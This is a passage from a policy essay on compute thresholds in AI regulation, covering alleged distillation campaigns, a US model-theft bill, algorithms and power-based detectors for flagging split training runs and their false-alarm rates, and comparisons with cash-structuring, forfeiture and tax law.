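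In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of running 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 fraudulent accounts in six weeks. In July, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Kratsios didn't explain how the government knew. Kratsios also said that legitimate distillation plays a vital role in open innovation.

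In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, published in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six companies of distilling US models, adding StepFun and Z.AI to the four that Anthropic had named. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and argued that DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

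Some details in the advisory are questionable. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but those two models came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the dates as printed can't be right. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published under a permissive licence, so learning from it wouldn't normally require permission. Neither problem disproves the main accusation, but both are reasons to ask for the underlying evidence.

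### Replies and critics

China's Foreign Ministry called the accusations unfounded, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to requests for comment. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, quotes a Commerce Ministry spokesperson who called distillation a neutral and common practice that American companies also use. That is true of the technique, but it doesn't address the charge about fraudulent accounts.

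Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, objects that the US government applies a double standard by defending American companies that train on other people's writing while condemning Chinese companies that train on American models' outputs. A week before the agencies' advisory, the Justice Department had argued in court that training AI models on copyrighted text without a licence is fair use. The comparison is strongest for training itself and weaker for getting access under a false identity, which would be deceptive whatever the customer did with the outputs.

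EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the published figures don't measure how much China's AI sector as a whole depends on distillation. Even for one company, a count of exchanges doesn't show how much worse the model would have been without them.

### A bill about access

In the U.S. Congress, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) would punish "model extraction attacks". As introduced in April, it defines these as extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorisation to build or improve another model. The extraction must also involve getting around access controls, using false credentials, or breaking terms of service that specifically forbid training on the outputs. The government would publish a list of foreign attackers and could freeze their American assets. The bill explicitly excludes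 training that the model's owner permits.

The bill would let officials infer the purpose of queries from all the circumstances, including the queries' volume and timing, their concentration on particular abilities, the coordinated use of several accounts, and a match with another model's development schedule. These factors closely resemble the evidence Anthropic offered in February.

A House committee approved an amended version of the bill by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's tracking page, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen urged Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026). Hansen confuses distillation with one way of abusing it by describing it as a process that uses false accounts. In October, members of both parties proposed a milder measure that would have the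 government develop guidance on distillation attacks, according to Johnson's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026).

Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, calls H.R. 8283 a strong starting point but wants changes to protect legitimate research. A Taiwanese news report, *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), describes two objections in more detail. First, critics say terms of service are a poor basis for federal sanctions because they are private contracts that companies can change at any time. The critics would require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. Second, they say the public list needs better evidence than the AI companies' word, and they want a published summary of the evidence for each name.

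The first objection is serious for honest developers outside the United States, because under the introduced text any foreign person who carries out an "attack" becomes an "entity of concern", not just companies from China or Russia. A European university that trained a small model on a chatbot's answers, in breach of terms it hadn't read closely, could meet the definition without creating any false accounts.

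### Permission and compute limits

A developer's right to use a model's outputs does not determine whether the resulting model exceeds a compute limit. In the teacher-student example, the company owned both models and needed no permission, yet the student would exceed a limit of 10^25 that included the compute of all ancestor models. If a rival had built the same student from outputs obtained through fake accounts, it would have violated the owner's terms, but the student's total compute under the EU guidelines would still be 3 × 10^24.

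The compute involved in the alleged campaigns was probably small. Assume, generously, that each of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February statement involved 10,000 tokens, and that Claude used a trillion parameters for each token. Generating the data would then have taken

(16 × 10^6) × 10^4 × 2 × 10^12 = 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP

or about 3% of the EU's main threshold. Data like this can be very valuable to a student while hardly changing its compute total.

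Fake accounts are good evidence that a customer wanted to hide its identity from the model's owner. A Chinese laboratory had a reason to do that whether or not any compute limit existed, because Anthropic wouldn't have served it openly. To treat the accounts as a sign of structuring, an inspector would need evidence linking them to a limit, such as a plan comparing the student model's expected total compute with a threshold. Hiding the source can still cause trouble under a compute rule, because a developer who won't say which model generated its training data can't give the regulator an honest estimate of the compute that produced it.

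## How detectors flag split work, and how often they would be wrong

Resumed jobs, repeated fine-tuning, linked sites and reused models leave traces in records that cloud companies mostly keep already, so software could search those records for structuring. Seferis and Fist propose two algorithms for this. The first sorts jobs by how much they resemble training. The second adds up jobs that might belong together, and the result is used to decide whether an inspector should look at the customer.

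### What cloud companies would have to know and share

The proposal depends on five assumptions. Fewer than ten cloud companies can host the training of a frontier model (one of the most advanced of its time). These companies can record each job's hardware, duration, network traffic and energy use. They verify who their customers are, and they report large jobs to one another or to a central body, using identifiers instead of names. Lastly, training usually takes about 100 days, and Seferis and Fist assume that no developer would accept more than about 18 months. They therefore consider a rule effective if evading it would stretch training to three years or more.

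Reporting is the hardest of these to arrange, because countries would have to agree on a common procedure. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies calculate each customer's total compute from allocation logs and billing records. It also concludes that these companies would probably need to share information, since a customer can use several at once.

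### Sorting the jobs

The first algorithm checks each job against three fixed thresholds: C for total operations, R for operations per second, and B for the bandwidth between machines. It labels a job "training" if the job reaches all three thresholds or the customer declares it to be training. It labels any other job "potentially training" if the job reaches one or two thresholds, and "non-training" if it reaches none.

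For a legal limit of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest setting C at 10^24 so that the parts of a divided run still show up. They want R low enough that a developer who stayed below it would need three to four years to train a frontier model. If such a model takes 10^26 FLOP, three years gives

R = 10^26 / (3 × 3.16 × 10^7) ≈ 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP/s

which is the output of about 2,700 H100s at 40% utilisation. With the EU's limit of 10^25, R would be ten times lower, or about 270 H100s.

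B corresponds to the speed of the best links between chips. Because crossing one threshold is enough, a large weather simulation could also count as potential training. Seferis and Fist accept this, since they would rather inspect a harmless job than miss a training run. They also argue that a disguise can only add activity to a job, not reduce the compute, speed or bandwidth the training needs.

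### Adding the jobs up

The second algorithm takes one customer at a time and examines every interval between the start of the first job and the end of the last. Within each interval, it collects the jobs that could be training and adds up their compute in three ways:

- jobs that ran one after another
- jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data, D
- both kinds together

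The algorithm returns "to-be-inspected" if any of these totals reaches the legal limit, or if any total divided by the time taken reaches R. Otherwise it returns "benign".

The algorithm doesn't check whether a later job continued an earlier one, so several unrelated models trained in turn can exceed the limit together. In effect, it counts successive jobs per developer even where the law counts per model. It also sets no maximum interval, so a customer who kept 200 H100s busy with small, unrelated models could reach 10^25 FLOP after four years.

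The speed test has the opposite problem because it has no minimum duration. Under a limit of 10^25, a customer who trained on 300 H100s for one afternoon would be due for inspection. Requiring both a high compute total and a high speed would prevent this, but then nobody would look at a fast run until it had passed the limit.

Seferis and Fist go through the forms of structuring one by one to argue that their method works. They didn't run the algorithms on real or simulated jobs, so they report neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate.

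### Four honest projects

The table shows what the algorithms would return for an honest example of each practice, with R set by the three-year rule and C set at a hundredth of the legal limit. Llama 3.1 is a real project, and the other three are invented. The updates run on 2,000 H100s and the teacher trains on 10,000, all at 40% utilisation.

| Honest project | Compute added up (FLOP) | Limit of 10^25 | Limit of 10^26 |
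|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, trained in hundreds of jobs on 16,384 H100s | 3.8 × 10^25 | Inspect (total and speed) | Inspect (speed) |
| A base model and three later updates | 1.05 × 10^25 | Inspect (total and speed) | Benign |
| One model trained for 60 days at four sites, with 100 H100s at each | 8 × 10^23 | Inspect (speed) | Benign |
| A teacher, the data it generated and a student, all from one company | 4.3 × 10^25 | Inspect (total and speed) | Inspect (speed) |

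Five of the six "inspect" results don't depend on split work, because a single fast job was enough to trigger the speed test. Llama 3.1 would have triggered it within its first few hours, even under the 10^26 limit, which the finished model never reached.

In the four-site project, by contrast, each site alone is too slow to reach R, so the algorithm flags the customer only because the sites exchange data. The whole run used 8% of the legal limit. If four separate organisations had supplied the sites, the algorithm would have returned "benign" for each, because it examines one customer at a time.

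For the teacher and student, the algorithm adds up everything the company ran, including the generation of training data. This total is the same as under the strict approach, which counts all of a model's ancestors, and is about 14 times the student's total under the EU guidelines. The algorithm can't apply the guidelines' exclusions because the records don't show which model each job served.

Across both limits, the algorithms flag a developer for inspection six times. No one split work to avoid a rule in any of these cases, and in three of them the developer has no model over the limit. The other three flags could still be useful, because a regulator has good reason to ask whether the developer has given notice of its over-limit model.

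### Traffic between sites

Seferis and Fist defend their test for parallel jobs by writing that a training run normally "should not exchange any data to the outside world". On this view, a job that looks like training but sends data elsewhere is suspicious. Large runs may once have fit that description, but Google's four-region run and Covenant-72B both relied on regular exchanges between distant sites.

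An honest multi-site run can easily exceed D. Seferis and Fist would set D by multiplying the size of a frontier model by the number of updates, then reducing the result by a few orders of magnitude. For the earlier 70-billion-parameter model, the product is 14 million GB, so D might be about 14,000 GB. Sites that exchanged updates only every 100 steps would still each send ten times D. The test can therefore show that several jobs form one run, which helps in adding up compute, but it can't distinguish honest multi-site training from structuring.

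Traffic is also hard to measure job by job. *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes a cluster used to develop language models, whose network switches recorded only the combined traffic of all jobs. A second job on the same part of the network inflated the figures for the job being studied. A regulator who used such figures could attribute one customer's traffic to another.

Detailed records of who sent data to whom work better. Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *LLMPrism*, used one minute of these records to sort 2,880 chips into 19 training jobs, and the teams running the jobs helped confirm the result. The method works because chips communicate only with others in the same training job. But the researchers tested it on one company's internal training cluster, so the result gives no false-alarm rate for a mixed population of customers. When a run spans several cloud companies, each sees only its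 own part of the traffic. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) considers parallel structuring hard to detect in that case unless the companies share data.

### The cost of an unneeded inspection

Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because they assume each one is a small burden. They assume this because only a few companies can afford to train frontier models and only a few cloud companies can host them. (They write "false negative" in this passage but describe a false alarm.)

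This is reasonable for a domestic rule with a compute limit near the frontier. If ten companies train at that scale, the regulator probably already knows them all, and an inspection may begin with a phone call about a run the company has announced. Missing a dangerous model could be far worse than making a few unnecessary calls.

The assumption becomes weaker as the limit falls. With R at 270 H100s, the hardware that triggers an inspection would have cost about $8 million in 2025, and customers can rent it by the hour. A limit that low would reach many start-ups and some universities. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which starts monitoring at 10^22 FLOP, would reach even smaller developers. A small developer may have no compliance staff, and a week of answering questions could delay its work or worry its investors. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that lowering the maximum size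 of unmonitored clusters would make tracking harder and more intrusive.

Inspections are also riskier between rival states. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider a treaty whose parties might cheat with all the resources of a government. They think even fairly small data centres may need monitoring, and that classifying work from power use is "likely difficult" against a state with those resources. The alternatives they suggest include visits by foreign inspectors and temporary access to code. A false alarm under such a treaty could expose trade secrets or start a diplomatic dispute, and a government that suffered several might stop cooperating.

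Some governments have lawful reasons to hide a computing site, such as military research, and even one mistaken inspection could reveal what they wanted to protect. A secret site built to evade the rules wouldn't appear in the records of commercial cloud companies, so the algorithms would miss the developer the regulator most wanted to find while falsely flagging customers who had used a registered provider.

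Cloud companies and regulators may also disagree about how many false alarms to accept. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a detector that estimates the probability of training and lets its user choose the probability that triggers an alarm. They expect a regulator looking for secret training to choose a low threshold, and a cloud company to choose a higher one to avoid flagging legitimate customers.

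### Error rates in experiments

Several teams have measured how well a detector can recognise training from outside. The most recent experiment, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), put a current sensor around a chip's power cable. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated the power use of a whole data centre and searched for the rhythm of training, in which chips alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) also measured current. Rahman and Tajdari used the readings that chips report about their own power, temperature and memory.

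| Source | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimpson, November | 23.4 hours of current from one H200 chip | Flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows with training, 0.6% of those with text generation and 0.1% of idle ones |
| Kimpson and colleagues, October | Simulated data centre | Found at least 96% of undisguised training, with false alarms set at 1% of five-minute windows |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, September | 930 ordinary recordings from one H200, with 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads | 97% accuracy on models the detector had not seen |
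| Rahman and Tajdari, June | 1,404 runs on nine types of chip | 98.2% accuracy, with false alarms on 3.06% of other work |

Small error rates can produce many alarms because these detectors make a new decision every few seconds or minutes. An error rate of 0.6% per five-second window comes to about four mistakes an hour. Kimpson therefore raised an alarm only when the detector had flagged three out of five consecutive windows. That left one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At the same rate, a facility that monitored 1,000 chips separately would have more than 100 false alarms an hour.

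The low rates also depend on training the detector on the same kind of honest work it will later check. Kimpson's detector was trained on the operator's declared work and flagged anything that didn't resemble it. When Kimpson left out prompt reading, the stage in which a model processes a user's request before answering, the detector flagged every instance of it. In another test, when its text-generation samples came from a few minutes on one day, it flagged 29% of the text generation from other days.

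Making a detector better at catching disguised training can also make it flag more legitimate work. Gargiulo and Kulp published two versions of their detector, one trained only on ordinary work and one also trained on examples of disguised training. On Kimpson's recordings, the first version misclassified 2.4% of legitimate prompt reading as training, and the second misclassified all of it.

Across a whole data centre, other legitimate work can have the same rhythm as training. Kimpson and colleagues mention large batches of model evaluations, servers that only process prompts, and the chips' power management. Their detector would also flag fine-tuning or small training runs that the rules permit, and it can't measure a run's size.

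The Seferis–Fist algorithms need operation counts, and power readings are a poor way to find them. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used measurements from Nvidia A100 chips to calculate how much hidden work a power reading might fail to rule out. In the worst case, it was 116% of what the chip could have done in the same period using the declared number format. (The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a faster format.) With much more information, including the ability to run the declared work again, the figure fell to 5.9%. A cloud company can set a better upper limit by knowing which chips a customer rented and for how long.

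All four detectors look for training or for undeclared work, and none of the experiments measured how often a detector flags an honest run as structured. Resuming from a checkpoint and fine-tuning a model are both training, so even a perfect detector would send those jobs to the second algorithm. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) predicts that training and ordinary use will become harder to tell apart as their computations grow more alike.

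### Why most flags could be false

How far a regulator can trust a flag depends on how common structuring is, as well as on the detector's error rates. Suppose a regulator screens 1,000 customers, of whom 10 are structuring their work. The detector flags 95% of those 10 and 10% of the 990 honest customers. On average, that gives

0.95 × 10 = 9.5 correct flags

0.10 × 990 = 99 false flags

Of the 108.5 flags, 9.5 are correct, or just under 9%. A flagged customer is therefore more than 90% likely to be honest, even though an honest customer has only a one in ten chance of being flagged.

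The table shows how the share changes if the false-alarm rate falls and everything else stays the same.

| False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5 | 99 | 8.8% |
| 1% | 9.5 | 9.9 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 1.0 | 91% |

Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last few offenders. At a 10% false-alarm rate, catching all 10 offenders would raise the share of correct flags to only 9.2%.

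Nobody knows how many customers would structure their work under a real rule. If one in 1,000 did, fewer than 9% of flags would be correct, even with a false-alarm rate of 1%. For the same reason, published accuracy figures look better than they would in use. About 97% of the training flags in Rahman and Tajdari's main test were correct, but 62% of the runs in their collection were training. If training made up 1% of the work on a monitored system and the error rates stayed the same, about a quarter of the flags would be correct.

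Repeated screening adds to the problem. If honest customers had a 1% chance of a false alarm each month, and the errors were independent, about 11% of them would be flagged at least once in a year. The errors probably wouldn't be independent, because a developer who trains at several sites would trigger the same test every month for the same innocent reason. A second flag from that test would therefore provide little new evidence about the developer.

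Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to investigate but doesn't establish a violation. The same should apply to a flag from the Seferis–Fist algorithms. In the example with a 10% false-alarm rate, a flag raises the probability that a customer is structuring from 1% to almost 9%. That is high enough to justify asking which model the jobs belonged to and why the customer divided them, but far too low to conclude that the customer broke a rule.

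## How other laws judge split transactions

How lawmakers write the rule determines whether a developer's reason for splitting a run matters. Banking, tax and competition law already address split transactions, and each treats motive differently. The closest precedent for compute structuring is the US law on cash deposits.

### The $10,000 report

US banks must report cash transactions over $10,000 to the Treasury. Under the federal regulation in eCFR's *Aggregation*, a bank must treat connected cash transactions it knows about as one, even if the customer used different branches. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that runs the system, gives the example of someone who deposits $5,000 in a personal account and, later the same day, $6,000 in an employer's account. A bank that knows about both must report $11,000, whatever the customer's reason for making two deposits.

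Under the regulation, a bank adds up only a customer's cash transactions at that bank in one business day. Someone with $18,000 could deposit $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday, and the bank would not have to report either deposit. Congress closed that gap in 1986 with *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* (31 U.S.C. 5324), which makes it a crime to structure a transaction "for the purpose of evading" the report. Offenders face up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases, even if they earned the money lawfully.

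### What prosecutors have to prove

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf et ux. v. United States* (1994) concerned a man who lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino. When Waldemar Ratzlaf returned with $100,000 in cash, a casino official told him that the casino had to report cash transactions over $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque. The casino provided a limousine to take him to local banks. He learned that banks had to file the same report, so he bought several cheques, each for less than $10,000 and each from a different bank.

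Ratzlaf admitted he did this to avoid the reports. But the law then punished only people who broke it "willfully". The court decided, by five votes to four, that prosecutors therefore had to prove he knew structuring was illegal. The trial judge had told the jury this proof was unnecessary, so the court overturned the conviction.

The majority argued that people can have harmless reasons for avoiding a report, such as a fear that it will attract burglars, and that deliberately staying below a threshold is often legal. Under an 1862 tax, a cheque for $20 or more needed a two-cent stamp, and the court had said in 1873 that a customer could lawfully avoid the stamp by paying with two $10 cheques. The four dissenting judges thought that splitting tens of thousands of dollars to avoid a known reporting duty was hardly innocent, and that the ruling would make most prosecutions difficult or impossible.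 The majority replied that juries could infer what a defendant knew from what the defendant did.

Congress sided with the dissenters within nine months by giving structuring its own penalty clause without the word "willfully". Prosecutors now have to prove that a person split the cash, knew that banks must report large transactions, and meant to avoid the report, but no longer that the person knew structuring was a crime.

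The present law thus prohibits splitting deposits to stop the bank from reporting them, whatever the motive for avoiding the report. A shopkeeper who deposits $9,500 twice a week to reduce her chance of a tax audit is breaking the law, and so is a customer who splits deposits to avoid reports for fear of burglars. A shopkeeper who splits her deposits because her insurance covers no more than $10,000 in cash is not breaking it, because she would do the same if there were no report to avoid. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that splits a run to spare its staff the paperwork on a harmless model is structuring.

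### Seizures based on deposit patterns

The government could also take the money without convicting anyone. Under civil forfeiture, agents of the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) needed only probable cause to get a seizure warrant. To keep the money, the government had to show that a violation was more likely than not.

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) examined these cases in *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017). Its auditors started with 431 investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which the IRS had seized assets mainly for structuring. They drew a random sample of 306, dropped five that didn't fit, and read the warrant applications, interview notes and court papers for the rest. They couldn't tell where the money came from in 23 cases.

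In 252 of the remaining 278 cases (91%), the money came from a legal source. The IRS established tax violations in 21 of those 252. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million, an average of about $74,000 per case, although the auditors found no evidence of any offence except the alleged structuring. Most of the owners ran businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as restaurants and petrol stations.

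The agents relied mainly on patterns of deposits and withdrawals. The auditors obtained documents showing the grounds for suspicion in 235 cases. The agents cited transactions between $9,000 and $10,000 in 89% of these cases, and transactions on consecutive days in 86%. But in 29% they also cited transactions over $10,000, which someone trying to avoid reports would be unlikely to make. They drew on an interview with the owner before the seizure in only 3% of cases, so judges usually approved the warrants without hearing any other explanation.

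Of the 229 owners the agents interviewed, 54 gave an explanation that the auditors judged reasonable, such as an insurance limit or the need for cash to buy stock. In 43 of those cases, the auditors found no evidence that the agents had considered the explanation.

In 141 of the 229 interviews, or 62%, the owner knew about the reporting form and admitted keeping transactions under $10,000, so the 91% figure should not be read as the share of owners who were innocent of structuring. Some of those admissions may be unreliable, because agents explained the owner's rights in only five interviews and often mentioned the seizure only at the end. Still, the agents seem to have been right about the structuring more often than not. They were much less successful at finding the drug dealers and other criminals the programme was meant to stop. A compute regulator could make the same mistake by treating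 proof that a developer split a run as proof that the model is dangerous.

The programme also gave law-enforcement agencies a financial interest in seizures. By September 2015, the government had approved payments of $25.3 million to agencies that helped with the cases, out of $57.5 million forfeited since the start of the 2012 fiscal year. The courts did little to correct mistakes, because only one of the 252 owners whose money was legal took the case as far as a judge's decision, and she won because the government had filed its claim too late.

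### The reforms

The IRS changed its policy in October 2014, shortly before the *New York Times* published an article about the seizures. It stopped pursuing money from legal sources except in exceptional circumstances, and the number of structuring investigations with civil seizures fell from 171 in the 2014 fiscal year to 22 in the next. It later wrote to about 1,800 owners explaining how to ask for their money back. But it rejected the auditors' view that it should return the whole $17.1 million, because the law had never required seized money to come from an illegal source.

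Congress made the restriction permanent in 2019. Under the amended U.S. Code, the IRS can seize money for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner structured it to hide another crime. The IRS must try to find and notify the owners within 30 days. An owner who asks for a hearing in time normally gets the money back unless a court finds probable cause within another 30 days. These limits apply to IRS seizures, and structuring legal money is still a crime.

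The next reform concerned the banks, which must file a suspicious activity report when they suspect structuring. Many filed one whenever a deposit came close to the $10,000 threshold. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued jointly with four banking regulators, explains that transactions at or near that amount do not by themselves require a report. The bank must know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer designed them to avoid the reporting rules. It doesn't have to document a decision not to file. The guidance leaves the law unchanged, and banks can still use automated monitoring. FinCEN (2025) presented the guidance as a way to direct effort towards more valuable reports.

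The ordinary cash reports are a burden too. According to a congressional letter summarised by Orrick (2026), banks filed about 21.5 million of them in 2025. The letter also cites a 2024 Government Accountability Office finding that law enforcement had accessed only 5.4% of such reports.

One reason for the volume is that the threshold has been $10,000 for more than 50 years, while prices have risen seven- or eightfold. In July, lawmakers from both parties urged FinCEN's director to raise it (Roland, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026). In September, the Treasury was considering higher thresholds that would also depend on how long a bank had known its customer (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026). Similarly, more developers can afford to cross a fixed compute threshold as chips become cheaper.

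### Digital platforms

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) imposes extra duties on "gatekeepers", the largest online platforms. The thresholds for this status include 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 13(1) forbids companies from splitting their services "in order to circumvent" the thresholds, whether by contract, technical means or any other method.

This is a purpose test, like the one for cash deposits, but under the article, a split made to avoid the threshold can't prevent the European Commission from designating the company as a gatekeeper. If a company divided a messaging service with 60 million users into two services with 30 million each, and the Commission found that it had done this to avoid the threshold, the company would still have a gatekeeper's duties. Once the Commission suspects such a split, it can demand any information it needs to decide.

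The Commission can also designate a platform below the thresholds after a market investigation. It has a similar power under the AI Act over models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Under both laws, a company that splits its work to stay below a threshold may still have to meet the duties.

### Economic substance in tax law

Under US tax law, the government can challenge an arrangement without finding a written admission of its purpose. Courts developed the economic-substance test, and Congress wrote it into 26 U.S.C. 7701(o) in 2010. Under the test, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from its effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose for it other than that effect.

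Suppose a company expects a complicated deal to earn it $10,000 before tax and save it $5 million in tax. The profit is so small relative to the tax saving that it would do little to help the deal pass the economic substance test. If the deal fails, the company loses the tax benefit and owes a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if it didn't disclose the deal properly. Good faith is no defence to the penalty.

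The test still involves purpose, but it depends heavily on evidence about costs and profits. A taxpayer who can show a good business reason is unlikely to fail it just for having also noticed the tax saving. Courts apply the test only where the doctrine is relevant, and ordinary choices that Congress meant to allow, such as financing a company with debt instead of shares, generally remain legal even when tax is the deciding reason.

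### Adding up regardless of motive

The banks' same-day rule doesn't depend on motive. A related rule covers car dealers, jewellers and other businesses that receive large cash payments. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), they must add up instalments for a single transaction or for "two or more related transactions". If the first payment is $10,000 or less, the seller keeps adding for up to a year. Someone who buys a $15,000 car in three monthly payments of $5,000 therefore triggers a report with the third, whether she pays monthly because of her salary or because she wants to avoid a report.

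This rule is the closest of these to the way the AI Act and SB 53 count compute. The difficulty is deciding which purchases are "related". Purchases more than 24 hours apart count as related if the seller knows, or has reason to know, that they belong to a connected series. Somebody still has to judge whether the sales are connected, but nobody has to judge the buyer's intentions.

### Comparing the tests

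| Test | Whom it wrongly catches | Whom it lets go | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of purpose | Honest people with a suspicious pattern, if officials accept the pattern as proof | Evaders who leave no trace of their reasons | Plans, messages, testimony, or conduct with no other likely explanation |
| No other good reason | Honest people who made a poor decision or kept no records | Evaders who can point to a real saving | Prices, costs and the alternatives available at the time |
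| Automatic aggregation | People who never meant to avoid anything, and people whose separate projects look related | Anyone whose transactions nobody can connect | Who made each transaction, and what connects them |

How much a wrong result matters depends on its consequences. An honest car buyer caught by automatic aggregation is only reported to the Treasury. The harm becomes serious when the rule catches millions of people, or when crossing the limit is itself illegal, as it would be under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. In the IRS cases, by contrast, the government had to prove purpose, but it could take the money first and look for proof afterwards, so the strict test protected owners much less than it seemed to.

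Requiring proof of purpose also means that many people go free. TRAC's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, part of a database of federal prosecutions, lists four convictions under section 5324 in the 2026 fiscal year. That count may be incomplete, but it is very small compared with millions of reports.

Banking law uses two of the tests together. It uses automatic aggregation to determine when the bank must report, and proof of purpose to determine whether the customer has committed a crime. The combination also suits compute rules, because the regulator can learn about a large model without accusing anyone and can punish a developer only with evidence of intent.

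### One run at two providers

Suppose cloud providers must report any training run above 10^25 FLOP. A developer performs 6 × 10^24 FLOP at one provider, saves a checkpoint, and performs another 6 × 10^24 at a second provider to finish the model. The total is 1.2 × 10^25, but each provider sees a run below the reporting threshold.

Under a purpose test modelled on section 5324, the regulator would first have to show that the developer knew about the limit. This requirement matters in banking, where 59 of the 229 owners interviewed for the audit didn't know about the reporting form, but a company spending millions of dollars on training could hardly claim ignorance. The case would then depend on why the developer changed providers. If the lease had ended and the first provider had no chips left, the developer would have done nothing wrong, and nobody would have reported the run.

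Under a test modelled on economic substance, the regulator would compare the move to a second provider with what the developer could have done instead. At 40% utilisation, the second half of the run takes about 4.2 million chip-hours on H100s. If the second provider charged 40 cents less per chip-hour, the developer would save about $1.7 million. Even after spending $300,000 in staff time and fees to transfer the checkpoint and data, it would save $1.4 million, which is a good reason to move that is unrelated to the limit. If the second provider charged the same or more, the developer would need another reason, such as better reliability or an earlier start date.

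With automatic aggregation, the run is over the limit and somebody has to report it. But copying the banks' rule exactly wouldn't work, because a bank adds up only the transactions it knows about, and the second provider may not know about the first. The regulator would have to make the providers share their records or, as the EU does, put the duty on the developer, who knows about both halves.

The results depend on what the developer's records contain.

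| What the records show | Proof of purpose | No other good reason | Automatic aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lease ended and the new provider was cheaper | Not structuring | Passes | Report due |
| The new provider cost more, and the plan was to stay under the limit | Structuring | Fails | Report due |
| The new provider was cheaper, but the plan was also to stay under the limit | Probably structuring | Passes if the saving was a substantial reason | Report due |
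| Both providers charged the same, and nobody recorded a reason | Not proved | Probably fails | Report due |

The developer in the last row could be honest and badly organised, or dishonest and careful, and would get the benefit of the doubt under a purpose test but not under an economic test. The third row is the hardest for a legislator, because section 5324 doesn't specify what happens when avoiding the report is one of several purposes. A compute rule should address this explicitly, since a developer who knows about a limit will often mention it in planning documents even when it makes the decision for other reasons.

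If the developer itself has to report the total, the offence to investigate would be failing to report it, and the reason for the move would matter mainly as evidence of whether the failure was deliberate.

### Where the comparison fails

A bank can add up a customer's deposits because money is interchangeable. Two deposits of $9,000 make $18,000 in either order. Two training jobs of 6 × 10^24 FLOP, however, make a model of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP only if the second builds on the first. If they trained two unrelated models, the total would describe neither. A rule that counts compute per model therefore needs evidence of lineage, the record of which earlier models, checkpoints and jobs a model came from.

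A customer can also split a deposit into any amounts with almost no effort or expense, while splitting a training run across providers takes engineering work and may leave chips idle. Splitting a run for no apparent benefit is therefore more suspicious than splitting a deposit. But uneven pieces are normal in training, so an inspector can't simply apply a bank's criteria for suspicious patterns.

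The 2019 reform has no obvious equivalent for compute. Cash reports exist mainly to help investigators find other crimes, so it made sense to protect people whose money was lawful. A compute threshold exists because the model itself may pose risks. A developer with peaceful aims may still have trained a model whose risks nobody outside the company has assessed. Its good intentions are a reason for a lighter penalty, or none, but they don't make up for the missing notification.

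The comparison is weakest for treaties between governments. A prosecutor can subpoena a depositor's records and take the depositor to court, but no international court can jail a government, and many governments don't accept a court's authority over them without their consent. The purpose test in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would therefore be hard to enforce, especially because a government that had ordered the evasion would also control the documents and witnesses that could prove it.

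A count that ignores motive is easier to apply between states. Under general international law, a government can usually break a treaty without intending to. Other parties could therefore object to an undeclared total without first proving why the work was split, though they would still have to find all the parts.

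## Evidence that work was split on purpose

To prove structuring, an investigator must show that several pieces of work together exceed a limit and that someone divided them to avoid the rule. Technical records can often prove the first, but investigators have to infer the second from what people did, wrote and said.

### A smaller model or a hidden one

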